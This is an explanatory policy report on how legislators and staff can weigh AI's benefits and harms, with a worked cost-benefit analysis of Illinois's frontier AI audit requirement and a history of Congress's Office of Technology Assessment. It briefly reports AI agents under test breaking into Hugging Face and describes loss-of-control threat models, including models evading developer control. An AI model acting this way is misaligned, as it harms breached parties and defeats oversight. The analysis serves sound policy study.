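# How legislators and their staff can reason about the benefits and harms of advanced AI

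## What a legislator's office has to weigh, and with what help

Advanced AI, or frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the more capable ones expected to follow. Lawmakers in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have spent the mid-2020s deciding whether and how to regulate its developers. In 2025 California and New York passed laws requiring these developers to adopt safety frameworks, assess critical risks and report serious incidents (Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*).

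Few legislators who vote on AI laws know the subject well. A member of Congress may deal with defence, farm policy and taxes in the same week, and depends on others to work out what an AI bill would do, whom it would help and what it would cost. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, described the usual request from congressional aides as "my boss wants to do something on AI", with no further direction.

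### Who reads the bill

In the US Congress, a new bill normally goes first to a committee. The committee's staff, who work on its subject, help draft and revise the text and prepare the hearings. *Good Intentions Cue Taking Committee Reports and Congress*, an article in the Houston Law Review, explains that a few members specialise and the rest defer to them so that a large body of generalists can make law.

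A member outside the committee relies on personal staff, aides who work for one legislator across many subjects. The aide who follows the bill is usually a legislative assistant. *Congressional Staff* (2025), a Congressional Research Service report, analyses job advertisements that members placed over a decade. In those for legislative assistants, the duties include covering one to nine issues, drafting bills, writing memos and floor statements, answering constituents' mail and meeting advocacy groups. Many of these jobs require no more than two years' experience in Congress. A legislative director supervises the assistants, briefs the member on all policy matters and, in a House office, often covers some issues too. The member makes the decisions, with advice on priorities from the chief of staff.

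Advertisements show what offices want, which may differ from what they get. Furnas and LaPira's *Congressional Brain Drain* drew on surveys of nearly 800 congressional staff in 2017 and 2019. The average legislative staffer worked on two to six issue areas every day, and the average tenure was 3.1 years. An aide who started in January 2023, when ChatGPT was new, and stayed for the average tenure would have left by the spring of 2026.

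Legislators have few of these aides. As of its June 2026 update, the Committee on House Administration's *Members' Congressional Handbook* (2023) limits a House member to 18 permanent staff and four others, such as interns and part-timers. *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen, 2023) reports an average of 15 per office, with about eight in Washington and the rest in the member's district. Those eight have to handle the press, the member's schedule and the running of the office as well as policy. A British MP has three to five staffers, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems, according to *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez's account of her work for the campaign group ControlAI. Civil servants do more of the policy work in a parliamentary system, so the smaller British office has less to draft, but its MP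 still has to vote.

Party leaders fill part of the gap, and they have an interest in how the vote goes. James Curry, a political scientist at the University of Utah, argued in *To Be Effective Legislators, Members of Congress Need Expert Resources* (2015) that reading a bill is far from enough, because most members lack the background to see what its provisions would do. They turn to their leaders, who present the bill in a way meant to win their votes. According to a Washington Monthly discussion of Curry's book on the House, this method is most effective when leaders release a long bill at the last minute, along with talking points and short summaries.

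House staffing has shifted from committees towards party leaders. Petersen counted 1,891 House committee staff in 1977 and 1,170 in 2023, a fall of 38%, while leadership staff roughly tripled from 62. Curry reports that leadership staff grew almost ninefold between 1979 and 2009, but Petersen, using House telephone directories, counted 65 and 219 for those years, an increase of a little over threefold. That is still a large shift towards staff who promote the party's position.

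Congress also has non-partisan support agencies that provide it with research, audits or budget estimates. In *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (2023), the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, cites research in which even the most ideological staffers trusted these agencies twice as much as outside sources that shared their politics. Congress has nonetheless cut these agencies. Between 1994 and 2015, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, lost nearly 35% of its staff and the Congressional Research Service lost more than 27%. In 1995, Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment.

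### Whether the help is enough

The figures reformers quote most often on this question are ten years old. In 2016 the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that works with congressional offices, surveyed 184 senior staffers. Roll Call's *Congress Is Broken and Staff Members Know Why* (2017) reported that 81% called access to high-quality, non-partisan expertise within the legislative branch "very important", and 24% were "very satisfied" with what they had.

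The foundation has repeated the survey since. In its summary of the latest round, it reports that the "very satisfied" share rose from 12% in early 2022 to 32% in late 2023, and credits a House committee on modernising Congress for the rise. That may be right, but the evidence is thin. According to *State of the Congress 2024* (Goldschmidt, 2024), the foundation invited about 2,700 staffers, of whom 138 (5%) took part, and removed neutral and "don't know" answers before calculating the percentages. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about eight points either way, and this sample was not random because staffers chose whether to respond. It is safer to conclude only that in each round most respondents with an opinion were not "very satisfied". The questions were about expertise in general, and the last round closed in November 2023, before most of the current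 argument about AI.

LegBranch's *Staff have the skills to assist Congress, but they need more resources*, however, reports a 2017–2018 survey in which a majority of respondents said their offices had the skills they needed. The survey drew 525 replies from more than 12,000 invitations. The two findings are compatible if what offices lack is time, and in Goldschmidt's survey 81% reported feeling overwhelmed by the demands of the job.

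AI has added to those demands, above all in the states. Legislators in 48 US states introduced 1,346 AI bills in roughly the first half of 2026, an average of 28 per state, according to Transformer. Other counts differ, presumably because trackers disagree about what makes a bill an "AI bill". Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), written from the point of view of startups, gives a count of more than 1,500 in 45 states. The number of bills nearly doubled from 634 in 2024 to 1,208 in 2025, according to the tracking firm MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. Most AI bills fail (Brennen found 109 new AI laws on the books by July 1, 2026), but an aide cannot know in February which ones will pass.

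The bills also don't all go to one aide. The new laws cover companion chatbots, health insurers' use of AI, software that adjusts prices to the customer, and frontier models, so they may go to whoever handles children, health, consumer affairs or security. The Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) complains that lawmakers have had little chance to study the costs and benefits of these rules. The complaint is fair, but an office with no time to study a rule's drawbacks also has no time to study the harm of going without it.

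Companies are ready to explain AI to legislators and their staff. According to Transformer, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google spent $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI spent $6 million combined. The Meta and Google figures cover all their lobbying, not only AI.

### Measured, projected and conjectured effects

The claims that reach an aide's desk differ greatly in how anyone could know whether they are true. Some describe effects that researchers have measured, at best by comparing what happened with and without the technology. A good example is the randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening among about 106,000 Swedish women that Gommers and colleagues published in The Lancet in January 2026. Radiologists working with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for the usual pair of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers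 that surfaced between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but chance could explain that difference. Investigators can also document harmful events where nobody can run a trial. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the independent evaluator METR described the following month.

A projected effect is a forecast made by applying a model to measured quantities, and readers can inspect and change the model's assumptions. Economists' projections of AI's effect on productivity show how much those assumptions matter. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that widespread adoption could add nearly 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for ten years. Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), estimated that total factor productivity,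 a broader measure, would rise by no more than 0.66% over the whole ten years. He took the share of tasks that AI could affect, about a fifth, kept only the quarter or so that firms would find worth automating within a decade, and multiplied the result by an average cost saving. The difference between the two measures doesn't explain a gap of more than tenfold. Both estimates predate the AI agents of 2026.

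There are projections of harms too. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency expected the electricity use of the world's data centres to more than double between 2024 and 2030, to about 945 terawatt-hours a year, with AI as the main cause. If utilities spread the cost of new supply across all their customers, households pay part of it. Brennen describes a 2026 Oklahoma law that directs utilities to recover such costs from the large users.

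Other effects are conjectures, which people argue for from how AI systems work and where they seem to be heading, without a series of past cases to extend. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. In 2023 he signed a public statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". García Martínez shows this statement to legislators. One person can consistently hold both conjectures, since both assume that AI will become far more capable than it is now.

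The labels show only how strong the evidence is, so a conjectured harm may be likely and a measured one may be trivial. Effects also change category. For example, agents breaking out of a test was once a thought experiment, but it has since happened.

### The views a legislator will hear

Some people oppose slowing AI development because, if a cure or a safer car arrives two years late, people die in the meantime. The investor Marc Andreessen makes nearly the same argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). They also point to competition with China. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes a race in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economically and militarily. Startups also object to uneven rules. Engine notes that a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. How much these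 arguments count against a particular bill depends on how much delay it would cause. A ban on training new models would cause far more delay than a duty to report incidents, and advocates on this side do not always distinguish between the two.

**Present harms come first.** Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors objected that a 2023 call to pause AI development focused on imagined future systems. They wrote that the harms are already here and come from companies exploiting workers, taking people's data, flooding public life with synthetic media and concentrating power. Others who share the priority stress children's use of chatbots or insurers' use of algorithms. State legislatures have mostly worked this way. AEI's *More than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* found that in 2025 they concentrated on uses whose harms people already understand, such as fraud.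 In 2026, by Brennen's count, they passed 14 laws on companion chatbots or similar products. The approach suits harms that show up early and often, but it is less useful against a rare, very large harm, because the first clear case may be the disaster itself.

**AI is a normal technology.** In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity. They distinguish inventing new methods from building products and from adoption. They argue that the economic transformation will take decades because adoption moves only as fast as people, organisations and laws can change. They want governments to build resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and recover. They also want governments to avoid drastic measures premised on superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at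 nearly all intellectual work. Rapid progress in what models can do does not refute their argument, because it concerns how AI is used. The argument is less reassuring about harms that a single system could cause by acting outside its limits, since those do not require adoption.

**Loss of control could be catastrophic.** Developers train an AI system on large amounts of data rather than writing its abilities line by line, and inspecting the result reveals little about how it works. García Martínez describes AI to parliamentarians as "grown, not built". Companies are also making these systems more autonomous. People who hold this view fear that a system more capable than its makers could pursue aims that nobody chose, and that nobody could then stop it. The system would not have to be conscious or malicious. These people want developers to show that a system is safe before the public uses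 it, as makers of bridges, medicines and aircraft must. Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, said in 2025 that losing oversight of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". Critics object to the comparison with bridges because engineers know how bridges fail and can calculate a safe load, while nobody has an agreed test for whether a future AI system would stay under control.

A legislator can hold more than one of these views without contradiction. For example, they might think that AI will spread slowly through the economy and that chatbots are hurting children now.

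### Why a plain tally fails

An aide who lists the benefits and harms of AI and compares the lengths of the two lists may learn only who had the staff to fill the longer one. A company can itemise what a new rule would cost it, but nobody can list the people the rule would save by preventing an accident.

Even an accurate list would mislead, because the benefits and harms fall on different people. Interim results from the Swedish trial showed a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload. That helps a clinic short of radiologists but may hurt a radiologist looking for work. The direct costs of a law on frontier AI fall on a handful of developers, who know they will bear them. Its benefits, if it has any, go to a large public to whom the issue matters little compared with others.

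Compliance costs begin when a law takes effect, but the harm it prevents may be decades away. Economists discount later effects, and the choice of discount rate can determine whether the law's benefits exceed its costs. A loss of $100 million in twenty years counts as about $55 million today at 3% a year and about $26 million at 7%.

The office also has to decide how to weigh the conjectured benefits and harms. Leaving them out treats them as zero, which is itself a very confident estimate. Taking them at face value lets whoever imagines the largest stakes determine the decision, and both sides can do this, since one can point to a century of medical progress and the other to human extinction.

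Another problem with the columns is that they list the effects of AI rather than the effects of the bill being voted on. A law that makes frontier developers publish safety plans would not affect the Swedish screening software, so the extra cancers detected with that software count neither for nor against the law. Cost-benefit analysis compares a measure's expected gains and losses with what would happen without it, so it begins by removing every entry that the bill would not change.

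## A worked example: is an audit requirement worth its cost?

On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require the largest AI developers to undergo yearly independent safety audits, starting in 2028. Most of the rest of the law, Senate Bill 315, resembles laws that California and New York already had, so a staffer can weigh the audit requirement almost on its own. The calculation below uses illustrative figures for costs, harms and effects to show how the method works, not to predict what will happen in Illinois.

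### What the audit involves

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* puts the duty on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. From 2028, each must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

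Every year the developer must hire an outside auditor to check whether it has "substantially complied" with these duties. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require them to stay on its premises. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

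The audit has limits that reduce its value. It covers the framework and related disclosures, but not the law's separate rules on incident reports and whistleblowers. The auditor also measures each company against that company's own standards, as NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) points out, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The penalties are small for companies of this size, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If an audit cost $20 million, a developer could save money by skipping it and paying the fine, although a lawsuit from the attorney general would hurt its reputation.

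### The decision and the baseline

The question here is whether an Illinois frontier AI bill that already requires safety frameworks and incident reports should also require an audit. Whether Illinois should regulate frontier AI is too broad to answer with a calculation.

The staffer then has to work out what would happen without the audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) compares the three states' laws. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires an audit. Both use the same revenue and computing thresholds, except that New York's also requires a model to have cost more than $100 million in computing. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident in New York and Illinois, and 15 days in California. New York sets its threshold for a catastrophe at 100 people rather than 50. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according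 to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a year before the Illinois audits begin.

Frontier AI developers sell their models nationwide, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard. Published frameworks and incident reports therefore belong in the baseline. If they would have prevented an accident anyway, preventing it doesn't count as a benefit of the audit.

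The baseline for comparison should also include some voluntary checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that developers sometimes give outside assessors access to confidential information, usually under private contracts that let the developer influence what the assessors examine and publish. An audit that replaced one of these reviews would add less than an audit of a company that had no such review.

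The baseline can also change if other governments adopt audit requirements. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal bill with its own system of third-party audits, which Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* calls the bill's best section. If Congress passed the bill, the Illinois audit would add little, and SB 315 already lets developers comply through an equivalent federal law. Similarly, if a second state copied the Illinois audit, its law would have small benefits and small costs because the companies would already be being audited.

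### Who gains, who loses and how anyone knows

Developers pay the auditors' fees and a share of the state's administrative costs, and their employees spend time on the audits. The fees are a gain for the auditing firms. These costs are projections for now, but staffers can ask for real figures once companies sign contracts.

Users of AI would lose if the audits delayed new models, though such a delay is conjecture. The law doesn't require a developer to hold back a model until an audit is finished, but a company might do so anyway if its safety staff were busy with the auditors.

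According to Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while trade groups warned about liability, standards and the effects on open-source work. The companies' support suggests they expected to be able to bear the cost. They may also have expected their competitors to have more trouble bearing it.

The public gains if the audit makes a disaster less likely, though that effect is also a conjecture. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing safety plans is not enough, because many of the important details are confidential and because companies that check their own work have a poor record in other industries. They also warn that an audit can turn into a box-ticking exercise, that there are too few auditors, and that a correct finding may be out of date within weeks because the systems keep changing.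 They grade audits on four levels, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust, and consider the two most demanding levels not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

They also worry about companies shopping for a favourable auditor. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

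### The break-even rule

Suppose that, without the audit, there is a probability p each year of a disaster that would cost L. The expected loss is pL a year. If the audit removes a share r of the risk, the probability falls to p(1 − r) and the expected loss falls to p(1 − r)L. The audit therefore saves prL a year on average. If it costs C a year, it is worth having when prL is greater than C, which is the same as:

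p > C / (rL)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, the lowest chance of the harm at which the measure is worth its cost. If the audits cost $200 million a year (ten companies at $20 million each), the disaster would cost $1 trillion, and the audits remove 5% of the risk, then rL is $50 billion and the break-even probability is $200 million divided by $50 billion, or 0.4%. On these figures, the audits are worth their cost to anyone who thinks the chance of such a disaster is above 0.4% a year, or about 4% over ten years. The staffer only has to judge whether the probability is above or below that threshold.

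Now suppose the audits also delay new models, costing people $10 billion a year in lost benefits. The total cost becomes $10.2 billion a year, and the threshold rises to 20.4% a year. To support the audits, a legislator would have to believe there were roughly even odds of a trillion-dollar disaster within three years.

The table changes one assumption at a time. All the figures are illustrative.

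| Change from the starting figures | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Audits cost $400 million | 0.8% |
| Audits remove 1% of the risk | 2% |
| Delay loses $1 billion of benefits | 2.4% |
| The disaster costs $100 billion | 4% |
| Delay loses $10 billion of benefits | 20.4% |
| Delay loses $50 billion of benefits | Over 100%, so the audit is never worth it |

The result depends mainly on delay, which accounts for 98% of the cost in the $10 billion case, so arguing about auditors' fees would waste hearing time. If new models brought $100 billion a year more in benefits than the ones they replaced, a $10 billion loss would mean a delay of about five weeks. An opponent who relies on such a loss should explain how a yearly audit would cause that delay when no release has to wait for it.

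A supporter has to defend r in the same way. They could reach 5% by assuming a 50% chance that a company is breaking its own framework, a 50% chance that the auditor notices, an 80% chance that the company then fixes the problem, and a fix that removes a quarter of the risk. Multiplying these gives 5%. If the fix removes only a twentieth of the risk, r drops to 1% and the threshold rises to 2%. The assumption about how much risk the fix removes is the weakest, because it depends on whether the frameworks contain the right precautions.

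The size of the disaster matters too. The law applies to incidents that do just over $1 billion of damage, but removing 5% of the risk of a $1 billion loss would save only $50 million a year even if the loss were certain. At a cost of $200 million, the audit makes sense only as protection against disasters of more than $4 billion.

Finally, the staffer has to count the same people when estimating the harm and the cost. Illinois has just under 4% of the US population. If a legislator counts only the 4% of the harm that would fall on Illinois but all of the audit's cost, the threshold rises from 0.4% to 10%. This comparison leaves out harm to people outside Illinois but includes the cost to companies based elsewhere, which bear most of it.

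### Lives, later losses and extinction

US agencies put a dollar value on preventing deaths using the "value of a statistical life", which is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Agencies use values of about $10 million or more, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025). At $10 million per death, the $1 trillion disaster in the example is equivalent to 100,000 deaths with no other damage.

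Discounting raises the threshold much less than a $10 billion delay does. If the audit prevents a disaster in the same year that the companies pay for it, no discounting is needed. If this year's audits mostly help by building up a profession that prevents a disaster in twenty years, the threshold rises to 0.7% at a discount rate of 3% a year, or 1.5% at 7%.

When the possible loss is extinction, the method becomes unreliable. Valuing the 340 million or so people in the United States at $10 million each gives a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. The break-even probability is then about one in 850,000 a year, or 0.006% a year if delay costs $10 billion. But people's willingness to pay to avoid small risks is a poor guide to valuing a loss of this size, since the total is far more than Americans own. The sum also leaves out everyone in other countries and everyone who would have been born later. Some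 people give future generations so much weight that the loss is practically infinite. Any probability above zero then justifies any finite cost, so the calculation can't help a legislator choose between an audit and a complete ban.

Not every precaution against a very large loss is a good use of money. If another measure would remove more of the risk for the same $200 million, the state should fund that measure first.

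### Economic growth against the risk of extinction

Jones has tried to keep the calculation finite. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for much faster growth. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He calls these risk figures "completely made up". With these figures, it makes sense to keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because 10% growth divided by a 1% risk is ten. In the United States, a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption, and that multiple grows as people get richer.

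How fast it grows depends on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. Society should then use the AI for 40 years. That would make it 55 times richer if it survives, but there is a one-in-three chance that it does not. At a risk aversion of 2, well-being has a ceiling, however much a person consumes. Society should then stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen 57% and the risk of not surviving has reached 4%. At either level of risk aversion, society should not start at all if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%.

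Jones's second model is closer to the break-even rule. In it, using the AI brings a single, immediate risk of extinction, and he calculates the highest risk at which using it is still better than staying with 2% growth. He also considers the case where AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk with 10% growth | With 10% growth and half the death rate |
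|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk more than higher consumption does because the ceiling on well-being doesn't limit their value. Someone who is already rich gains little from a second fortune but a lot from another century of life. At a risk aversion of 3, even infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk only to 2.6% if AI does nothing for life expectancy. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk is 27%. When Jones lowers the discount rate, giving the future more weight, the first figure falls to 0.9% and the second rises to 91%.

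In the model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people would disagree, as Jones acknowledges, and would accept less risk. Other models also give very different cutoffs. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) assumes that AI raises growth to 30% a year, which should make it more attractive, but finds that society should develop it only if the one-off risk is below 0.28%.

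These cutoffs apply to the decision whether to use transformative AI at all, so a staffer can't use them directly in the audit calculation. They do help in weighing the harm of delay. If advanced AI would halve the death rate, even a few weeks' delay would mean many more deaths. But someone who opposes the audit for this reason has to believe both that the gains are coming and that the audit would postpone them.

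Jones's paper on spending estimates how much society should pay to make AI safer if development goes ahead, which is closer to the audit question. In the main case, he assumes a 1% extinction risk over ten years. He also assumes that money could remove half of that risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. With these assumptions and no weight on future generations, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year. He ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions and got an average of 8.1%, but the best amount was zero in a third of the runs, mostly those in which the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

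By comparison, $200 million is less than 0.001% of US GDP. The audit may still not be worth its cost, because Jones assumes that spending reduces the risk, while the staffer has to show that an audit would.

### Waiting to learn more

Jones's growth model also leaves out the possibility of waiting until the risk is lower. Economists have studied that choice since 1974, when *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by Arrow and Fisher, analysed development that would permanently destroy a natural area. They recognised that keeping an area intact has extra value if people may later learn what it is worth. This extra value is called option value or, in the technical literature and by the OECD, quasi-option value.

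Suppose the owner of a valley could make $60 million by building on it, and the untouched valley is worth either $100 million or nothing, with equal chances. On average the untouched valley is worth $50 million, so building looks better. Now suppose a study will reveal the true value in a year. If the owner waits, half the time the valley turns out to be worth $100 million and the owner leaves it untouched, and half the time it turns out to be worth nothing and the owner builds and makes $60 million. The average result is $80 million, so waiting is better unless the year's delay costs more than $20 million.

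People who want to slow AI down can use this argument, since nobody can undo an extinction or recall a model once anyone can download it. But policies can also cause irreversible harm, as the OECD notes. If a policy delays a new treatment, repealing the policy later doesn't help patients who have already died.

Arrow and Fisher assumed that the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land, as Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value*. But researchers learn much of what they know about AI's dangers by building and testing new models, so a complete halt would cut off some of the information that makes waiting worthwhile.

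The audit does better on this count, because it produces information while development continues. A later legislature can repeal it, though the companies would not recover what they had already spent. From January 2029, a state agency must also report each year on safety incidents and any changes the law needs. But the state will learn less than the auditors, because the Illinois General Assembly allowed developers to redact the reports that officials see.

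### Whether anyone can estimate the probability

Everything so far depends on comparing a threshold with p, and some critics think nobody can estimate p usefully. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues this about extinction risk. Insurers can predict car accidents from past accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but there is no comparable theory of AI. Forecasters are left with their own judgement, and a good record on elections does not show that someone can judge this risk. Ordinary scoring also can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates very rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it could take around 100 million forecasts to tell a perfect forecaster from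 one who never gives a probability below 1%.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a forecasting tournament from late 2022 to show how widely estimates of extinction risk from AI vary. The median AI expert put the risk by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster with a strong record put it at 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of numbers it cannot justify to them. They also compare arguments that rely on near-infinite losses to Pascal's wager, which holds that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God.

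In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson replied that governments have long acted on risks they could not calculate, including pandemics and climate change. He favours choosing the policy with the least bad worst case when a new technology carries a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe. Under this rule, someone still has to judge whether the risk is trivial. The rule also gives no clear answer when both choices have terrible worst cases, as they do for people who think delay would lead to millions of deaths.

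Tokson also suggests estimating the risk in parts: the chance that someone builds AI far more capable than humans, the chance that its aims conflict with ours, and the chance that it then destroys us. Each part has at least some relevant history, such as humans driving other species to extinction. But multiplying the estimates also multiplies their errors. If the parts are 50%, 20% and 10%, the total is 1%. Doubling all three gives 8%, and halving them gives about 0.1%.

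Tokson relies on a survey in which, he writes, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. Jones describes what appears to be the same survey more carefully, reporting a median answer of 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the people who chose to answer may not have been typical.

A different reply is that refusing to estimate a risk also assumes a value for it, as an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus argues in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which raises the question of how much. The same applies to votes. Under the break-even rule, a legislator who accepts the illustrative figures and votes against the audit is acting as if the yearly risk were below 0.4%, even if they have never named a number.

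This is a good answer to anyone who treats an unknown risk as zero, but it is less effective against the argument about justification. A legislator may think the risk is 1% and still believe that the state should not impose large burdens on people because of a guess. But a law that restricts people less surely needs less justification, and an audit restricts a company far less than a ban on training new models would.

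The disagreement also matters less for some versions of the audit than for others. If the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100, the experts' 3% is about 0.04% a year and the other forecasters' 0.38% is about 0.005%. If the audit causes no delay, both are well above the extinction threshold of one in 850,000 (about 0.0001%). If it causes a delay that costs $10 billion, the threshold is 0.006%, which is between the two estimates, so a legislator's vote would depend on which forecast they accept. The forecasts are four years old, and the calculation still assumes that the audit removes 5% of the risk.

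### Measures that work across a range of estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor do not want governments to do nothing. They want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Adding the cost of delay, D, and any side benefits, B, to the break-even rule shows what this requires:

p > (C + D − B) / (rL)

If the side benefits are at least as large as the combined cost, the measure is worth having even when p is zero. Otherwise, its total benefits have to cover that cost at the lowest probability the legislator takes seriously. Suppose reasonable estimates of the yearly risk of a $1 trillion disaster run from 0.01% to 10%. At 10%, the audit saves $5 billion a year on average. At 0.01%, it saves $5 million, so with no delay it would need $195 million of side benefits to cover its $200 million cost.

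The frameworks must cover protection against the theft of unreleased models, so an audit might prevent a theft that would be expensive even if it didn't lead to a catastrophe. Brundage and colleagues also expect customers, investors and insurers to benefit from verified claims. Nobody can yet say whether these benefits add up to $195 million a year. An audit could also do harm if a clean report made officials trust an unsafe system.

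Support from people with opposite forecasts is another sign that a measure might work across the range. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in 2025 with several people who expect AI to transform the world within a decade. They all supported transparency, whistleblower protections and regular independent audits. But they wanted auditors to evaluate the AI systems during and after training, while Illinois requires auditors to check only whether a company has followed its framework.

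A stricter audit of that kind would probably remove more of the risk and cause more delay. If the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster is 1%, removing 10% of the risk instead of 5% is worth an extra $500 million a year. To be worthwhile, the stricter audit's extra fees and delay would have to cost less than that in total.

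## Technical advice inside Congress: the Office of Technology Assessment and what replaced it

Two of the most important assumptions in the audit calculation were technical: how much of the risk an audit would remove, and how long it would delay new models. Until 1995, a congressional committee could ask Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to study such questions. OTA produced technology assessments, which are studies written for legislators on what a technology can do, whom it affects and what the policy options are.

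Congress created OTA in 1972, largely because members had to take the executive branch's word on technical matters. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees relied on testimony from scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its money. The 1972 law gave the office the basic job of alerting Congress early to a technology's probable benefits and harms.

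### How OTA worked

A study usually began with a request from a committee chair, who could act alone or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. OTA's board, or its director after consulting the board, could also order a study, but an ordinary member of Congress could not.

The board had twelve voting members, three from each party in each chamber. The chair passed between the House and the Senate every two years. The board appointed the director and set the office's policies. It could also subpoena witnesses and documents, but only by majority vote, so at least one member had to side with the other party. Executive agencies had to give OTA the information it asked for.

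Congress capped the office at 143 employees for most of its last decade, and the office relied heavily on contractors. For a major study it also recruited a panel of outside experts and interested parties, who criticised drafts but did not have to agree on the result. The finished report set out options and their likely consequences without recommending one. The engineering professor Jon Peha later defended this approach, arguing that many members want a trustworthy account of the pros and cons so that they can make up their own minds, and don't want to be told what to do.

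OTA produced about 750 publications, including background papers, memoranda and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. Its budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to about $22 million a year at the end, or roughly $41,000 for each member of Congress. Transformer puts the final budget at $45 million in today's money.

### From a request to a law

In the mid-1980s, the federal wiretap law still dated from 1968. It covered only conversations that a person could overhear and that a public telephone company carried. Nobody was sure what protection it gave electronic mail. A House subcommittee on civil liberties and the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs asked OTA to examine electronic surveillance, and the office published its report in October 1985.

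The advisory panel for the Office of Technology Assessment's *Federal Government Information Technology* (1985) had 20 members, including a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union, people from the computer industry and the director of Atlanta's public library. At a separate workshop, officials from the FBI and the Customs Service met civil liberties advocates and law professors. OTA also surveyed federal agencies. Of the 142 agency units that replied, 35 used or planned to use surveillance technology, and six of those listed monitoring or intercepting e-mail. The survey excluded the CIA and the National Security Agency because the study was unclassified.

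OTA found that someone could intercept an e-mail at five points: in the sender's files, in transit, in the recipient's mailbox, on paper once printed, and in the files of the company that carried it. The law gave little or no protection at most of these points.

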